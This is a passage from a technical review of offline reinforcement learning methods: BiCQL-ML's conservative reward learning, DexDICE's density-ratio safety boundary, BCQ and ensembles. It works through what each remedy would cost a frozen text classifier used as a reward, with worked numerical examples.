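The failed baseline suggests that cautious values can't repair a bad reward. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, nevertheless got good results by putting conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method, inside the reward-learning process. CQL adds a penalty to the usual loss for the value function:

average of (Q − target)² + α (average Q over actions from μ − average Q over recorded actions).

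The distribution μ covers a broad range of actions, and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes down the values of actions in general and pushes up those of recorded actions. If each value can change independently and the target stays fixed, the minimum is at

Q = target − (α/2) (μ/b − 1),

where b is the action's frequency in the records for that state. As b approaches zero, the value falls without limit.

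BiCQL-ML alternates between fitting Q in this way, with a slightly different penalty, and fitting a reward to Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. In a deterministic environment, if Q satisfied its ordinary target exactly, this difference would equal the old reward, and the reward would never change. The learning signal therefore comes from the conservative penalty, which raises the Q-values of recorded actions above those of the alternatives. In the failed baseline, the caution applies only to the policy's training and does not correct the reward.

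Park tested the learned reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it in the simulator. With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML did better than three other imitation methods on three of four robots, and ValueDICE, a ratio-based method, was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten demonstrations, BiCQL-ML was at least comparable on all four. The new policies could visit states far from the demonstrations, so the frozen reward must have been usable in many of them. But Park reports only the policies' returns, as curves, so the results don't show how accurate the reward was in those states. The paper also asserts, without measuring any ratios, that density-ratio estimates become unreliable outside the data.

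### A ratio used only as a boundary

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers on fixed data and then evaluates them only on that data. The method learns from two experts, one that is safe but may perform poorly and one that performs well but may be unsafe. A larger unlabelled dataset contains both experts' demonstrations and other behaviour.

One classifier separates the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled data and so estimates the ratio of their densities. The team uses this ratio to decide which pairs are safe, rather than as a reward. They set a threshold that just under 1 per cent of pairs from the safe demonstrations fall below, and they count any pair at or above it as safe. A second classifier compares the high-performing demonstrations with the unlabelled data, and its log ratio serves as the reward. The ideal policy is then the one closest to the high-performing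 expert, in KL divergence, among those that stay inside the safe region.

The algorithm trains a policy to copy recorded actions, using the two classifiers to weight each step, so neither classifier has to score an unrecorded action during training. Including the demonstrations in the unlabelled data also keeps the logits of positive samples finite. In the team's robot experiment, 10 of 114 episodes were safe demonstrations. If all episodes were equally long, a safe pair's ratio could be at most 11.4 and its logit at most 2.4, even for a classifier that memorised every sample.

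Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the ideal policy never enters the unsafe region. The proof assumes that the classifier's error is small on every state–action pair, which a low training loss can't guarantee. The policy they train gives every action some probability, so it can also leave the estimated safe region. They report that moving each proposed action back into the region makes this much less frequent but can't prevent it entirely, because some states may have no safe action.

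On 38 simulated tasks, DexDICE met the safety limit on 31 and had the best return of any safe method on 19. A version that penalised differences from the safe expert's distribution was safe on 32 tasks but had the best return on only 9. DexDICE's returns are probably higher because its boundary limits where the policy may go without making it copy how often the safe expert goes there. DexDICE also guided a real mobile robot to its goal in all ten trials without a safety violation, taking 16.9 seconds on average. A policy that copied only the safe demonstrations succeeded eight times and took 36.0 seconds.

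The method depends on overlap between the two experts. It performed poorly when given only two safe demonstrations or when at most 5 per cent of the high-performing demonstrations were safe.

### What the remedies cost a classifier

The most direct remedy is to stay near the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a policy's value is free of extrapolation error for every possible reward only if the policy sticks to recorded actions. Their algorithm, BCQ, trains a generative model on the records, samples ten likely actions from it, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. It was the only method to match or beat the data-gathering policy in all three conditions and in a fourth with noisy expert data. Allowing larger adjustments lowered its performance on expert data and made its value estimates less stable.

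Applied to a frozen text classifier, this would mean drawing ten answers from the training policy and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer's probability can then rise by at most a factor of ten, however wrong its score, so a region with a probability of one in a million could reach at most one in 100,000. The same limit also restricts improvements. In the earlier sky example, the student gives a worked example only 0.1 per cent of the time, so this procedure could raise the share to about 1 per cent, far below the teacher's 39.9 per cent. Offline learning has a similar problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from one policy, existing batch algorithms failed to outperform that policy.

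A boundary like DexDICE's allows larger changes because it includes everything that resembles the reference's samples, even if the student rarely produces it. It still excludes reference behaviour missing from the demonstrations.

A less obvious drawback of lowering scores outside the data is that good but rare actions within the data can lose value too. Suppose CQL chooses between two actions, with μ giving each a probability of one half and α = 1. If one action makes up 99 per cent of the records, the penalty raises its value by 0.25. The penalty lowers the value of the other action, which makes up 1 per cent, by 24.5, even if that action is better and this is clear from the records.

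For a classifier, the equivalent is to add artificial negatives in strange regions. If there are as many of them as student samples, and their distribution is u, the optimal logit becomes log(p/(q + u)). The repeated word from the sky example now has negatives and no positives, so its score falls as intended. But suppose that 1 per cent of the artificial negatives are explanations with a worked example, and the rest are outputs that neither model produces. The logit for a worked example drops from 5.99 to 3.59, and at λ = 1 the optimal policy gives one 5.7 per cent of the time instead of 39.9. The drop is this large because the student produced so few worked examples that the artificial ones outnumber them.

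Disagreement within an ensemble could show where to be cautious without anyone choosing negative examples. In skill discovery, disagreement between classifiers gives the agent an exploration bonus, but an offline learner would use it as a penalty. Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of four and ten value networks on expert data, and trained the policy to choose actions on which the networks agreed. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. The larger ensemble estimated uncertainty better but required more computation.

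A trainer could similarly use the lowest logit from several classifiers as the reward for each output. This would remove overestimates that only some of the classifiers share, but not errors common to all of them, such as a preference for length learned from the same samples. It would also lower the score of rare reference behaviour that the demonstrations happen to omit, because the classifiers have no shared evidence about it either.
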